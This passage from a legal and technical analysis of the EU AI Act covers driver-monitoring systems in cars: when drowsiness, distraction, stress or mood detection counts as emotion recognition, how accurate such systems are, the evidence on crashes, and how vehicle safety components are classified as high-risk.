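The recital and both sets of guidelines agree that drowsiness is not an emotion. A system that detects drowsiness can still count as emotion recognition if it also reports that the driver is bored, because the European Commission treats measuring employees' boredom as emotion recognition. The recital does not mention illness, but the words "such as" leave room for it, and the Commission has twice treated illness as something other than an emotion. Panic is a form of fear, so a system that checked for it before handing control back to the driver would be recognising emotions, even though it could save a life just as a system that detects heart attacks could.

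**Distraction.** The compulsory warning times the driver's glances, much as the exam software does. Systems covered by the planned rules on drivers whose minds wander may be harder to classify. Two passages in the 2025 guidelines suggest that inferring attention can be emotion recognition. One is the example of students' interest and attention. The other concerns lack of concentration among workers who operate dangerous machines. The European Commission discusses it under the safety exception to the ban, and no exception would be needed if the ban did not cover it.

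However, the student example describes an "emotion recognition" system, so the Commission may have meant software that measures attention through emotions such as boredom. Attention is also not an emotion in ordinary language, and the legislators dropped "states of mind". The narrow reading, which excludes attention itself, is better, but a careful carmaker would not treat it as settled.

**Mental workload** is how much of a person's mental capacity a task takes up. A car that could measure it might hold back a phone call while the driver crosses a busy junction. Neither the recital nor the Commission's guidelines mention it. It is neither a physical state like pain nor a feeling like anger, and the legislators dropped the terms that would most clearly have covered it. A fast pulse can indicate either workload or stress, so a value labelled "workload" may measure stress.

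No text mentions intoxication, but alcohol's effect on the body resembles fatigue and illness more than an emotion. The answer could change if the software first detected euphoria or aggression and inferred from them that the driver was drunk.

Stress is not among the recital's eleven examples of emotions, and a supplier could argue that a fast pulse and tense muscles are as physical as fatigue. The European Commission evidently disagrees. It says the health or safety exception does not allow employers to monitor stress levels generally, and it treats measuring workers' anxiety from their stress levels as banned unless the stress creates a specific danger. The example car's stress score therefore very likely counts as emotion recognition, though a pulse reading alone does not.

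The recital lists anger as an emotion. Detecting it for safety reasons does not change this, because the recital mentions accident prevention only in connection with fatigue. A car that detects road rage to prevent a crash is recognising emotions, just like one that picks music to suit the driver's temper.

**Mood-based lighting.** The closest example to mood-based lighting in the European Commission's draft guidelines is a smartwatch that estimates whether its wearer is sad, bored or happy and suggests improvements. The Commission counts this as emotion recognition even if only the wearer sees the result. The Future of Privacy Forum had objected that the law does not distinguish mood from emotion, but the Commission calls the watch a "mood monitor", which removes most of the doubt about whether mood is covered. A carmaker might try to avoid the rules by having a smile turn the lights warmer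 directly, without labelling the driver "happy". The Commission does exclude some uses of smile detection, such as a broadcaster counting its presenters' smiles. But if the carmaker sells the lights as matching the driver's mood, it is using the smile to infer an emotion, and the exclusion no longer applies.

**Intended lane change.** Software can predict from mirror glances and head movements that a driver is about to change lanes. Read literally, the definition of an emotion recognition system covers this software, because it infers a person's intention from biometric data. This result is odd, since a helpful driving aid would be classed as a high-risk emotion recognition system without recognising any emotion.

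A court could read "intentions" more narrowly, as covering only those tied to a person's emotional state. The Act calls these systems "emotion recognition systems", and the recital gives only emotions as examples. Examples from other sources also support this reading. Bird & Bird suggests that such systems might detect an intention to commit a crime, resign or die by suicide, and the European Commission describes a police camera that assesses whether an angry person will start a fight. No authority has yet adopted this reading.

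Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets a provider exempt a system on the Annex III list that poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes predicting a person's behaviour or movements, so a lane-change predictor may not qualify for the exemption. A carmaker can avoid much of the problem by predicting lane changes from the indicator, the speed and the car's position in its lane.

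The AI Act's workplace ban mentions emotions but not intentions, so it may not cover systems that predict whether a driver intends to change lanes. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban extends to intentions, but reports that the Dutch data protection authority thinks it does.

### One model with two outputs

A single trained model in the example car might compute both the drowsiness value and the stress score. The European Commission considers a system high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III, so the stress score would make the model an emotion recognition system. The fatigue exclusion would not prevent this, because it covers only the drowsiness value.

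Whether the drowsiness warning then becomes high-risk as well depends on how the carmaker builds the software. The European Commission wants to assess split systems as a whole if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. It excludes functions that are separable, that the provider puts into service independently and that do not contribute to the high-risk purpose. Two models that share only a camera could pass this test. Functions that share internal layers of a single neural network would be hard to separate, because retraining the network to measure stress could also change its drowsiness values. The drowsiness function would also fail the test if the stress score used drowsiness as an input. Carmakers therefore have a legal reason to keep the compulsory warnings in separate software.

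Suppliers may also deliver a model that can compute stress while the carmaker leaves that output switched off. Classification under Annex III depends on the system's stated purpose, so the capability alone should not make it high-risk. The workplace ban may be stricter, because a footnote to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines extends the relevant condition to technology that is "capable of inferring emotions" when a provider places it on the market. The Future of Privacy Forum still considers it unclear whether the ban covers systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function. A supplier to van makers would be safer removing the stress output than leaving it in the model switched off.

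Because the provider states the system's purpose, it has some influence over the classification, and it might call a stress score a "readiness index". The Commission's remark about angry attitudes suggests that renaming the score will not change the classification if the output still describes an emotion. A fleet operator may also buy a system that only measures alertness and later use it to judge how stressed its drivers are. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

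### Should the source of the signal matter?

In *Governing Mental-State Inference*, Horiuchi (2026), an education researcher in Tokyo, criticises the condition that the data must be biometric. Horiuchi compares two scores that classify a job applicant as emotionally unstable, one based on brain signals and the other on the applicant's writing. The accuracy, employer and decision are the same, yet the law may treat the scores differently.

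In a car, a voice assistant that infers irritation from pitch and loudness uses biometric data. An assistant that transcribes the driver's words and infers irritation from the text probably does not, since the European Commission excludes the analysis of written text from the definition of emotion recognition. A delivery company could estimate stress from late parcels and missed breaks without using a sensor to monitor the driver. The fleet manager might receive the same figure in all three cases.

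The workplace ban in Article 5(1)(f) refers to AI systems that infer emotions, without mentioning biometric data. The European Commission interprets the ban as limited to systems that use biometric data, for consistency with the definition of emotion recognition systems in Article 3(39). Bird & Bird also regards the difference in wording as an oversight, but the Court of Justice could decide otherwise. For the high-risk class and the duty to inform, the limit comes from the definition itself, so only the legislators can remove it.

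Horiuchi proposes a source-neutral rule. It would apply when technology produces a score, label or other output, when somebody presents or uses that output as evidence of how a person thinks, feels, attends or intends, and when the output can be linked to an identifiable person. A heart-rate report would not be covered until it became a statement about anxiety, attention or mood, and the provider's choice of label would not matter. Duties would increase with the consequences across three tiers, and the worst practices would be presumed prohibited.

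This rule would close the gap for the fleet manager's score, which would reach the highest tier if the company used it for important decisions about its drivers, whether it came from a face, a transcript or a delivery log. But the rule would probably also catch driver monitoring that the AI Act leaves alone, because attention is on Horiuchi's list. A distraction warning monitors the driver continuously, so it would fall at least in the middle tier, which requires explicit and renewable consent. Consent fits poorly with a warning that the law requires in every new car, although Horiuchi allows exceptions that have a specific legal basis.

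An advantage of the biometric condition is that an authority can check whether a system uses a camera more easily than whether an employer treats a number as evidence of someone's feelings. Horiuchi accepts that a broad category could cover ordinary software, and would exclude personalisation based only on expressed choices or observed conduct. Horiuchi also describes the tiers as a provisional legal design that nobody has tested in practice. The GDPR can already apply to both versions of a score as personal data.

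In cars, the gap is probably small for now, because the camera is already there and shows the driver more directly than a transcript does. That could change in December 2027, when a supplier could avoid the high-risk duties for emotion recognition by analysing the driver's words instead of their face.

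## How accurate the systems are and whether they prevent crashes

A fatigue detector falls outside the definition of emotion recognition even if it works badly. Its accuracy matters more when judging whether the safety gain justifies pointing a camera at every driver. The carmakers' case for the compulsory warnings and EPIC's case against emotion recognition both depend partly on how well the systems work.

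### What a drowsiness warning must achieve to pass

The EU's approval test for drowsiness warnings sets a low standard. At least ten participants drive in a simulator or on a road and rate their own sleepiness on the Karolinska scale about every five minutes. A warning counts as correct if the rating just before or after it is 7 or higher. If a driver reaches 8 without a warning, that usually counts as a miss. Sensitivity, the share of drowsy episodes that set off a warning, must average more than 40 per cent, or more than 35 per cent in tests on an open road. A system can miss more than half of the drowsy episodes and still pass. The European Commission wanted a level that was "realistic and attainable" because it considered the technology immature.

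The EU approval test for drowsiness warning systems sets no limit on false alarms. Carmakers must minimise errors, but the pass mark does not count warnings given to drivers who are wide awake. A device that beeped every five minutes regardless of the driver's state would reach 100 per cent sensitivity. Buyers therefore cannot tell from the approval how often a warning will be wrong.

Drivers' own ratings of their sleepiness are also unreliable. The National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Drowsiness Metrics and Thresholds* (2026) used data from 61 normally rested people whom researchers had made sleepy through undemanding driving on real roads. Compared with other measures of drowsiness, the drivers' Karolinska ratings had hit rates of 64 to 74 per cent and false alarm rates of 22 to 32 per cent. Drivers tended to rate themselves as sleepier than the researchers did.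 An approval test that relies on such ratings will sometimes record that a system missed a drowsy driver when the driver was in fact alert, so the system's true sensitivity may be higher than its test score.

Eyelid closure may be a better guide than drivers' own ratings of their sleepiness. *Moderate-to-Severe OSA and Objective Drowsiness Are Associated with Driving-Related Accidents*, a simulator study (OSA is obstructive sleep apnoea), linked accidents to drowsiness measured from eye closure but not to how sleepy drivers felt. The EU test lets carmakers replace the ratings with eyelid closure, brain-wave recordings or the judgement of at least three sleep experts watching video.

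Euro NCAP, the consumer programme that awards safety stars to new cars, does set targets for false alarms. Deans, Guy and colleagues (2025), in *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods*, a review for Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, list the levels it recommends from January 2026:

| Driver state | Minimum share detected | Maximum false alerts |
|---|---|---|
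| Long glance away from the road | 80% | One in 20 hours |
| Repeated short glances, phone use | 60% | One in 20 hours |
| Drowsiness | 40% | One in 2 hours |
| Microsleep | 40% | One in 100 hours |
| Sleep | 40% | One in 200 hours |
| Unresponsive driver | 60% | One in 1,000 hours |

Even a programme meant to push carmakers beyond the law requires only 40 per cent on drowsiness. Deans and colleagues suggest that the technology may still be developing, or that carmakers may be limiting warnings to avoid annoying drivers. A more sensitive threshold detects more tired drivers but also gives more false warnings to alert ones.

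### What happens outside the laboratory

Laboratory studies report much better figures. In *A Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection System Using MediaPipe and Eye Aspect Ratio* (2025), software with an ordinary webcam reached 92 per cent accuracy on ten people typing at a computer, in sessions meant to include both normal blinking and drowsiness. In good light, the software raised false alarms in 6 per cent of cases and missed about 3 per cent. This shows that cheap equipment can detect closing eyes at a desk, but not that the software would detect a driver getting tired on a motorway at night, with a moving head and passing headlights.

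Few developers test in those conditions. *Accuracy–latency trade-offs and absent embedded validation in deep learning driver drowsiness detection*, a systematic review of 33 studies, found only two that tested visual detection under explicitly adverse conditions, one with dim footage and the other with partly covered faces. In each, the software lost more than 40 per cent of its accuracy. The loss is relative, so a model with 99 per cent accuracy would fall below 60 per cent. Two studies with different data cannot establish a typical loss, but they are reason enough to distrust a 99 per cent score on clean images.

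Accuracy can also drop for people whose data was not used in training. *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which four men wore a wristband while supervising a partly automated Toyota on public highways. The wristband recorded pulse, skin conductance, temperature and movement, and a model used this data to sort each half-minute into one of four levels of awareness. A model trained on one man's data was right 93 per cent of the time for that man. Models trained on three of the men averaged 54 per cent on the fourth, compared with about 25 per cent for random guessing.

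The 93 per cent figure is probably too high. Each 30-second window began three seconds after the previous one, so neighbouring windows shared 27 seconds of data. The researchers divided the windows at random between training and testing, so the model was tested mostly on data it had already been trained on. The 54 per cent figure does not have this flaw, but four drivers are too few to predict how a commercial system would perform.

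Accuracy may also depend on how researchers make participants sleepy. *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025) notes that some studies use long, boring drives and others use sleep deprivation, and warns that a system trained on one may struggle with the other. For example, a system trained on rested volunteers driving on empty roads may be less accurate for a courier at the end of a double shift.

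### How many drowsiness warnings are correct

Most drivers are awake most of the time, so even a fairly accurate system can produce mostly false warnings. Three figures determine the result. Sensitivity is the share of drowsy periods that trigger a warning, specificity is the share of alert periods that correctly trigger none, and prevalence is the share of all periods in which the driver is drowsy. The share of warnings that are correct is then:

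(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a system just meets Euro NCAP's targets and judges the driver once every five minutes. Its sensitivity is 40 per cent. One false alert in two hours is one in 24 periods, so its specificity is about 96 per cent. *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) cites a large study of everyday driving that observed drowsiness in less than 2 per cent of sampled segments. The example uses a prevalence of 2 per cent.

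In 10,000 five-minute periods, the driver is drowsy in 200, and the system warns in 80 of them. It also warns in 392 of the 9,800 alert periods. Only 80 of its 472 warnings, or 17 per cent, are correct. Changing one figure at a time gives very different results:

| Change to the example | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 392 | 17% |
| Sensitivity 80% | 160 | 392 | 29% |
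| Specificity 99% | 80 | 98 | 45% |
| Prevalence 20% | 800 | 320 | 71% |

Doubling the sensitivity helps less than removing three-quarters of the false alarms. The last row could describe lorry drivers in the early hours of the morning, when the same system's alarms would usually be correct. The percentages are only illustrative because real systems do not assess each five-minute period separately.

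Owners' experience fits this pattern. Cox and colleagues, of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, surveyed 3,475 owners of Subarus with a driver-facing camera. Of those who had received a drowsiness alert in the previous 30 days, 81 per cent said they had been alerted when they were not drowsy, and 12 per cent said they had been alerted when they were about to fall asleep. These are percentages of drivers, not of alerts, and people can misjudge their own sleepiness.

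A mistaken entry in a fleet manager's records can harm a courier much more than a mistaken beep, which only annoys the driver for a moment. At the rates in the first row, five out of six entries would be wrong. Some suppliers reduce such errors by having people check each alert. Deans and colleagues describe Guardian, a system by Seeing Machines, whose analysts review every risky incident before they notify the fleet manager. Fewer errors reach the manager this way, but strangers probably have to watch footage of the driver.

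### Distraction is easier to detect

A camera can measure gaze more directly than sleepiness, which is why Euro NCAP can ask for 80 per cent on long glances. In the Subaru survey, 97 per cent of drivers who used the system had received a distraction alert in the previous month, while 37 per cent had received a drowsiness alert.

Many drivers thought some of their distraction alerts were wrong. Just over half had received one while changing lanes, when they had a good reason to look sideways. But 37 per cent mentioned adjusting or looking at the navigation, radio or climate controls, which a distraction warning should catch. Cox and colleagues conclude that misunderstandings about what should trigger an alert distorted drivers' sense of how often the system was wrong.

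Gaze is still an imperfect measure of attention. Deans and colleagues cite American research on partly automated cars in which drivers often reacted late to a threat even with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. A more accurate gaze tracker would not solve this, because the camera had measured their gaze correctly.

### Fewer lapses, but little evidence on crashes

A warning prevents a crash only if the driver responds to it. Brown, Gasper and colleagues (2026), in *NHTSA's DrIIVE Program*, a reissue of a 2022 report for the US road safety agency, tested drowsiness alerts on 48 people in a driving simulator. Each drove twice, once between 10 p.m. and 2 a.m. and once between 2 and 6 a.m. Drivers who received alerts had only a marginally lower rate of drowsy lane departures than those who did not, but they kept a significantly steadier speed and lane position. Alerts that escalated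 in stages worked better than single ones. Simulators let researchers study dangerously tired drivers safely, but the drivers know they cannot be hurt.

Fleet trials take place on real roads, and their results conflict. Fitzharris, Lenné and colleagues, in *Safety Use Case Analysis and Likely Benefits of DMS*, summarise three of them:

- In commercial fleets of heavy vehicles, warnings in the cab cut fatigue events by 66 per cent, and adding real-time feedback raised the reduction to 95 per cent.
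- In Australia, 21 drivers spent four weeks with alarms on or off. The alarms went with 55 per cent fewer fatigue events and 48 per cent less hard braking.
- In Ireland, a 22-month study followed 373 drivers of light commercial vehicles over about a million trips. Warnings more than halved distraction events for half of the drivers, but had little effect on phone use or fatigued driving.

The Irish study is the largest of the three for which Fitzharris and colleagues give a number of drivers, and its vehicles are the closest to a parcel van. It suggests that the courier in the example car might look at the road more often but drive just as tired. Fatigue events and hard braking are also only stand-ins for crashes. Deans and colleagues point out that crashes are so rare that a trial would need very many drivers to detect a reduction. They found no independent performance data on the systems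 that fleets add to vehicles after buying them, and could not check suppliers' claims of large reductions.

### The estimates behind the mandate

Without such trials, governments rely on models. In *Cost-effectiveness analysis of Policy Options*, Seidl, Khatry and colleagues (2018) calculated for the European Commission how many deaths three packages of safety equipment would prevent between 2021 and 2037, compared with leaving carmakers to fit the equipment voluntarily. The fullest package would prevent 24,794 deaths, and the smallest, which included no drowsiness or distraction warning, would prevent 14,639. The packages also contained emergency braking, lane keeping and better crash protection, so cabin cameras would account for at most part of the larger total.

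The effect of the distraction warning is easier to isolate in the figures for passenger cars, because the fullest package adds only distraction recognition and a reversing camera to the middle one. Together these two prevent 1,256 more deaths over 17 years, or about 74 a year across the 28 countries then in the EU. They raise the initial cost per car from €360 to €516 and lower the ratio of benefits to costs from 2.14 to 1.39, so the package's benefits still exceed its costs.

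Seidl, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Cost and benefit analysis of new vehicle safety technologies*, modelled each technology separately for Great Britain from 2025 to 2039. Making drowsiness warnings compulsory would save 784 people from death or serious injury, and distraction warnings would save 908. Intelligent speed assistance, which helps drivers keep to the limit, would save 5,505. Drowsiness warnings would return 23.6 times their cost and distraction warnings 3.2 times, probably because a drowsiness warning can use the car's existing steering sensor while a distraction warning needs a camera. This supports EPIC's argument that fatigue warnings don't need a camera, although Deans and colleagues rate steering-based detection as less accurate than cameras.

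Fitzharris and colleagues, one of whom works for the driver-monitoring company Seeing Machines, estimate the benefits of the more demanding Euro NCAP rules, under which the car monitors the driver and brakes or steers earlier if the driver is impaired. No field trial has tested that combination, so they assume it works 70 per cent of the time. They compare one year of avoided injuries with the cost of equipping every car and van in the Australian state of Victoria, and estimate that the benefits are 2.82 times the cost. The ratio is proportional to the assumed effectiveness, so the benefits would still cover the cost if the systems worked about 25 per cent of the time.

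The share of crashes that the technology could address matters just as much. Fitzharris and colleagues attribute 39.3 per cent of crashes that put someone in hospital to distraction or drowsiness, based on an in-depth study of 393 crashes. In British police records quoted by Deans and colleagues, fatigue accounts for 2.2 per cent and distraction for 4.3 per cent of collisions that killed or seriously injured someone. With the British shares, the equipment would take just over two years to pay for itself instead of about four months. The police figures are almost certainly too low, since a tired driver leaves little trace after a crash. Estimates for distraction also vary widely. The European Commission's *Report on Advanced Driver Distraction Warning systems* cites an American estimate of 16 per cent of fatal collisions, while the British records show 6.4 per cent.

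The models provide a reasonable economic case for cheap warnings, even if the warnings work far less well than their supporters hope. But they include costs such as injuries and equipment and leave out the intrusion of filming the driver, so they cannot be used to decide whether the filming is necessary under the GDPR.

### Do drivers leave the warnings on?

The models also depend on drivers keeping the systems switched on. In the Subaru survey, 87 per cent said they kept monitoring on for most or all trips. Another 4 per cent had switched it off in their personal settings, most often because it gave too many alerts. About 70 per cent wanted the system in their next car, and 19 per cent believed that an alert had helped them avoid a crash.

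These answers probably make the system look better than it is. Subaru invited 200,000 owners and only 1.7 per cent completed the survey, most of them men and most over 60. People who disliked the camera may have ignored the invitation or chosen another car. Drivers may also leave a warning on but ignore it. Earlier work by Fitzharris and colleagues suggested that at most one driver in five would respond properly to a simple message advising a break.

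### Whether software can read emotions

Much of the scientific doubt about emotion recognition goes back to a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues. They examined the common belief that a scowl means anger and a smile means happiness. They argued that software could infer an emotion from a face only if people reliably made the matching expression when they felt that emotion and seldom made it otherwise, across cultures and situations. The evidence fell short on each point. Angry people often do not scowl, and people who are concentrating sometimes do. The software could easily classify a driver frowning at a difficult junction as angry.

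The review found that faces carry some information, but too little to tell what a particular person feels. Its argument does not extend to drowsiness, because closing the eyelids is part of falling asleep. The review therefore supports EPIC's objection to the mood lighting and stress score much more than any objection to the compulsory warnings.

Accuracy figures for emotion software can be misleading because they depend on where the correct answers came from. Developers often train systems on photographs labelled by other people or on expressions posed by volunteers, and many voice collections use actors. A system that scores 90 per cent on such material usually agrees with the labellers or recognises the pose, but the score does not establish what anyone felt.

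Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, show what testing can achieve within that limit. They rebuilt the facial emotion software from an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. They then checked it for reliability and fairness, two of the six areas in an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The first version failed partly because its data contained too little information on race and age to test for fairness. With better data, the second version was more accurate and met the criteria in both areas. Supporters of the AI Act can cite this as evidence that documentation and testing duties improve a system. But the tests could not show that a viewer's expression matched their mood.

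Stress scores for drivers have the same problem, and developers have less to check them against. They could ask drivers how stressed they feel, put them in situations that ought to be stressful, or have observers rate them. Drivers and researchers disagree even about drowsiness, which can be checked physically by looking at the eyelids. The wristband study measured awareness rather than stress, but its models used pulse and skin conductance, which a stress score might also use, and they transferred poorly to new people. Before a fleet manager compares two couriers' scores, the supplier would have to show that the same score means the same level of stress in both.

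### Whose faces the software misreads

Errors are more common for some drivers than for others. Deans and colleagues report that cameras may work less well with some skin colours, narrow eye openings, glasses, sunglasses and facial hair, but they give no error rates for any group. According to its documentation, the RVS-350, a fatigue camera that can be fitted to existing vehicles, does not work for people with one eye, white eyebrows, or rough scars or wrinkles around the eyebrows. White eyebrows and wrinkles are common among older drivers.

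Software that uses one fixed threshold for everyone can mistake a naturally narrow eye for a closing one. The sleep apnoea study avoided this by continuously adjusting the threshold to each driver's own eyelid signal. This adjustment does not help when a mask or dark lenses hide the features the camera needs.

Averages can hide these differences. In the wristband study, the models trained on other drivers recognised the lowest level of awareness 96 per cent of the time for one man and 49 per cent for another, although all four participants were men. The EU drowsiness test has a similar weakness, because a system that caught 85 per cent of drowsy episodes in five participants and none in the other five would average 42.5 per cent and pass. The European Commission prefers a stricter criterion that accounts for the spread between participants, because it favours systems that work equally well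 for everyone, but carmakers can choose either. Ten participants are also too few to compare groups by age or skin tone.

Euro NCAP goes further than the EU rules and examines how systems cope with differences in age, sex, height, complexion and eyelid opening, and with objects such as masks and hats. The system must keep working fully for some of these, and for others it must at least notify the driver that it cannot. For several behaviours, such as eating or laughing, carmakers only have to report what happens. To compare error rates between groups, developers need data on traits such as ethnicity and a legal basis for using it.

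Face login can also fail. Subaru's camera recognises registered drivers so that the car can set their seat and mirrors, and 81 per cent of owners with a profile said it did so on most or all occasions. A driver whom it fails to recognise can adjust the seat by hand. Hands-free driving systems do not switch on if the car cannot detect the driver's eyes. A compulsory warning is harder to do without, and a driver whom the camera cannot read may get no warning when one is needed or a stream of false ones.

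## When a vehicle system is a safety component, and which articles then apply

Article 6(1) of the AI Act classifies parts of a car as high-risk roughly according to whether their failure could hurt someone. A driver could die if a drowsiness warning fails, so that matters in a way that a mood light showing the wrong colour does not. But because cars come under type approval, the Act itself imposes the fewest duties on the parts that matter most for safety.

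### The two conditions in Article 6(1)

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a safety component of a product covered by a law in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment before it goes on sale.

For cars, type approval serves as the third-party assessment, because an approval authority decides whether a model may go on sale. *AI Act and the Auto Sector*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, interprets the Act this way. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems describe third-party assessment mainly in terms of notified bodies, the independent organisations that test products such as lifts. Type approval follows a different procedure, but the draft also accepts "equivalent mechanisms" and treats strict scrutiny before sale as decisive.

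The third-party assessment condition concerns the car as a whole, so every AI system in a car meets it, whether it controls the brakes or the cabin lights. The classification therefore depends on whether the system is a "safety component". The exemption in Article 6(3) for systems that pose no significant risk covers only the uses in Annex III, so providers of safety components cannot use it. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page describes safety components as "always" high-risk when the product needs third-party assessment.

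The Commission's draft applies Article 6(1) no matter when a system is added to the vehicle, and covers software updates, add-ons and remote services. A fatigue camera that a fleet fits to its existing vans could therefore be a safety component.

### What the AI Omnibus changed in the definition

Under the original Article 3(14), a component counted as a safety component if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangered people's health and safety or property. The AI Omnibus kept both tests and added a definition of "safety function", under which a component has such a function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety or to property.

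The AI Omnibus also added three paragraphs to Article 6, and the first two concern safety components. Paragraph 1a excludes AI systems that serve only non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience, automation, performance, service efficiency or quality control. Under paragraph 1b, this exclusion does not apply to any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose.

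According to recital 7, the old definition was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. The amendment probably changes little for cars, because the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, based on the old definition, already tied the safety function to the provider's intended purpose and excluded much the same comfort functions. The legislators have mostly turned that interpretation into binding law.

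Paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety, while Article 3(14) still also mentions property. An electric tailgate that could at worst dent a garage ceiling might therefore have been a safety component before July 2026 but no longer be one.

### Comfort functions and lane assistance

A carmaker has much more control over the purpose test than the failure test, because it states the system's purpose itself, while the failure test depends on how the system behaves in the car. The European Commission illustrates the failure test with a gas boiler. Software that makes the flame burn more efficiently has no safety function, but it is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. Software that only schedules heating is not a safety component, because a mistake would result in a cold room or a higher bill.

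The Commission's vehicle example is lane assistance. It can be a safety component even if the carmaker markets it only as making driving more pleasant, because unexpected steering can cause a collision. By contrast, when a connected toy recommends the wrong music, nobody is endangered.

ERTICO, in *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, welcomes the new definition because it separates driver comfort from safety-critical controls. This separation works for a function that can only annoy the driver. But the lane-assistance example shows that labelling a function as comfort is not enough to exclude it from the definition if it can move the car.

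Under the draft, a fault meets the failure test only if it increases a hazard, for instance by keeping the product in an unsafe state or by preventing a protective response. A merely theoretical fault does not count, and neither does inconvenience or financial loss. Failures include false alarms, missed detections and outputs that come too late.

### Why a drowsiness warning qualifies

A drowsiness warning easily meets the purpose test because it is meant to prevent crashes, and the first item on the draft's list of typical safety functions is detecting situations that may lead to physical harm. A distraction warning qualifies for the same reason. Calling either one "user assistance" would not change this, because paragraph 1a excludes only the non-safety aspects of assistance.

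This is consistent with the Commission's view that detecting fatigue is not emotion recognition. A system that does not detect emotions can still be high-risk because people's safety depends on it.

The failure test is harder to apply to a system that only warns. If the alarm stays silent, the carmaker could argue that the hazard has not increased, because the driver is in much the same position as someone in a car without one. But a driver who has come to rely on the alarm may keep driving for longer, and the draft treats a missed detection as a failure. A system that brakes or steers when it classifies the driver as asleep meets the test more clearly, since a false alarm could stop the car on a motorway. For a system that only warns, the purpose test already decides whether it is a safety component, so the failure test does not change the result.

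Article 6(1) applies only if the warning system is also an AI system. A system that compares steering corrections with a few fixed thresholds may not be one.

### What is left of the Act for vehicles

High-risk status normally brings many duties, but Article 2(2) removes nearly all of them for products under the laws in Section B of Annex I. These laws include the type-approval framework (Regulation (EU) 2018/858) and the vehicle safety regulation. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026), a set of Commission slides for national officials, explains that Section B laws mostly have their own systems of supervision.

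The original wording, which the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces in its collection of AI laws, left only Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112. The AI Omnibus lengthened the list:

| Provision | Subject | Original Act | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6(1) | Classification as high-risk | Applies | Applies |
| Article 60a | Testing on real roads | Did not exist | Applies |
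| Articles 102 to 109 | Changes to vehicle and other product laws | Apply | Apply |
| Article 110 | Collective actions by consumer groups | Not listed | Applies |
| Article 111 | Systems already on the market | Not listed | Applies |
| Article 112 | Reviews of the Act | Applies | Applies |
| Article 57 | Supervised test environments (sandboxes) | Conditional | Conditional |
| Articles 58 and 59 | Further sandbox rules | Not listed | Conditional |

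"Conditional" means that the article applies only to the extent that the product law has taken over the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

The main addition is Article 60a, which lets member states allow carmakers to test high-risk systems in real conditions against Articles 8 to 15, the Act's requirements for such systems. A state that wants to allow this must adopt a framework, notify the Commission and require the carmaker to agree on a testing plan with the authority. The framework must also apply most of the safeguards for other real-world tests, including informed consent from participants. A carmaker could therefore test a drowsiness system on public roads against requirements that do not yet bind it.

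None of the listed articles requires a carmaker to manage risks, document training data or arrange human oversight. The drowsiness warning in the example car will be high-risk from August 2028, but that status alone will impose almost no duties on its maker.

Squire Patton Boggs pointed out in December 2025 that carmakers might also face the full requirements through the Radio Equipment Directive, because many vehicle parts contain radio transmitters and the directive is listed in Section A of Annex I, where the Act applies directly. The AI Omnibus has since largely closed this route for cabin systems. Under the new Article 6(1c), a third-party assessment no longer counts if the law requires it solely for risks other than health and safety, such as interference with radio signals. According to the Commission's draft, manufacturers may assess the safety of their own radio equipment.

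### How the requirements are meant to reach cars

The AI Act's drafters intended vehicle AI to be regulated. Articles 102 to 109 amend eight product laws, two of which cover cars, so that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes certain technical rules.

The European Commission's *Article 107* page gives the text for the type-approval framework. The duty applies when the Commission adopts delegated acts under Article 5(3) of the type-approval regulation. According to Squire Patton Boggs, these acts update the list of rules a vehicle must meet to be approved.

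The European Commission's *Article 109* page gives the text for the vehicle safety regulation. In that regulation, the duty applies to implementing acts under Article 11(2), which contain the technical specifications for automated vehicles.

Neither Article 107 nor Article 109 of the AI Act clearly covers the drowsiness and distraction warnings. Article 109 concerns implementing acts under Article 11 of the vehicle safety regulation, but the Commission set the rules for both warnings in delegated acts under Article 6. Article 107 might cover them indirectly if the Commission changed the framework's list to refer to new rules on the warnings, such as the UN regulations of March 2026. But Article 107 imposes no duty on the Commission when it only revises its own drowsiness or distraction act.

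Article 109 covers the systems in Article 11 of the vehicle safety regulation that check whether the driver is available to take over from an automated car. One camera could perform both this check and the drowsiness warning, but the Commission would have to consider the AI Act only when it writes specifications for the check, not when it revises those for the warning.

This gap may be an oversight. According to Recital 49 of the AI Act, the aim is to cover any relevant delegated or implementing act. The legislators also found that the equivalent article on aviation, Article 108, had missed some of the Commission's powers. The AI Omnibus corrected this by amending seven more articles of the aviation regulation, but made no such correction for vehicles. The Commission can still apply the AI Act's requirements to the warnings voluntarily, but the wording does not oblige it to.

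Squire Patton Boggs expected the high-risk requirements to "very likely apply in practice" to vehicles through these acts. That forecast is sounder for automated driving than for the warnings. Even where Articles 107 and 109 apply, the requirements only have to be "taken into account", so the Commission must consider them but could adapt them or leave some out if it gave good reasons.

The rules for machinery are an example of a stronger duty. The AI Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B, so machinery makers now come under the same exemption as carmakers. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an article from the French occupational safety organisation EUROGIP, they should no longer need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. In exchange, the legislators gave the Commission a deadline, expressly to avoid a legal gap.

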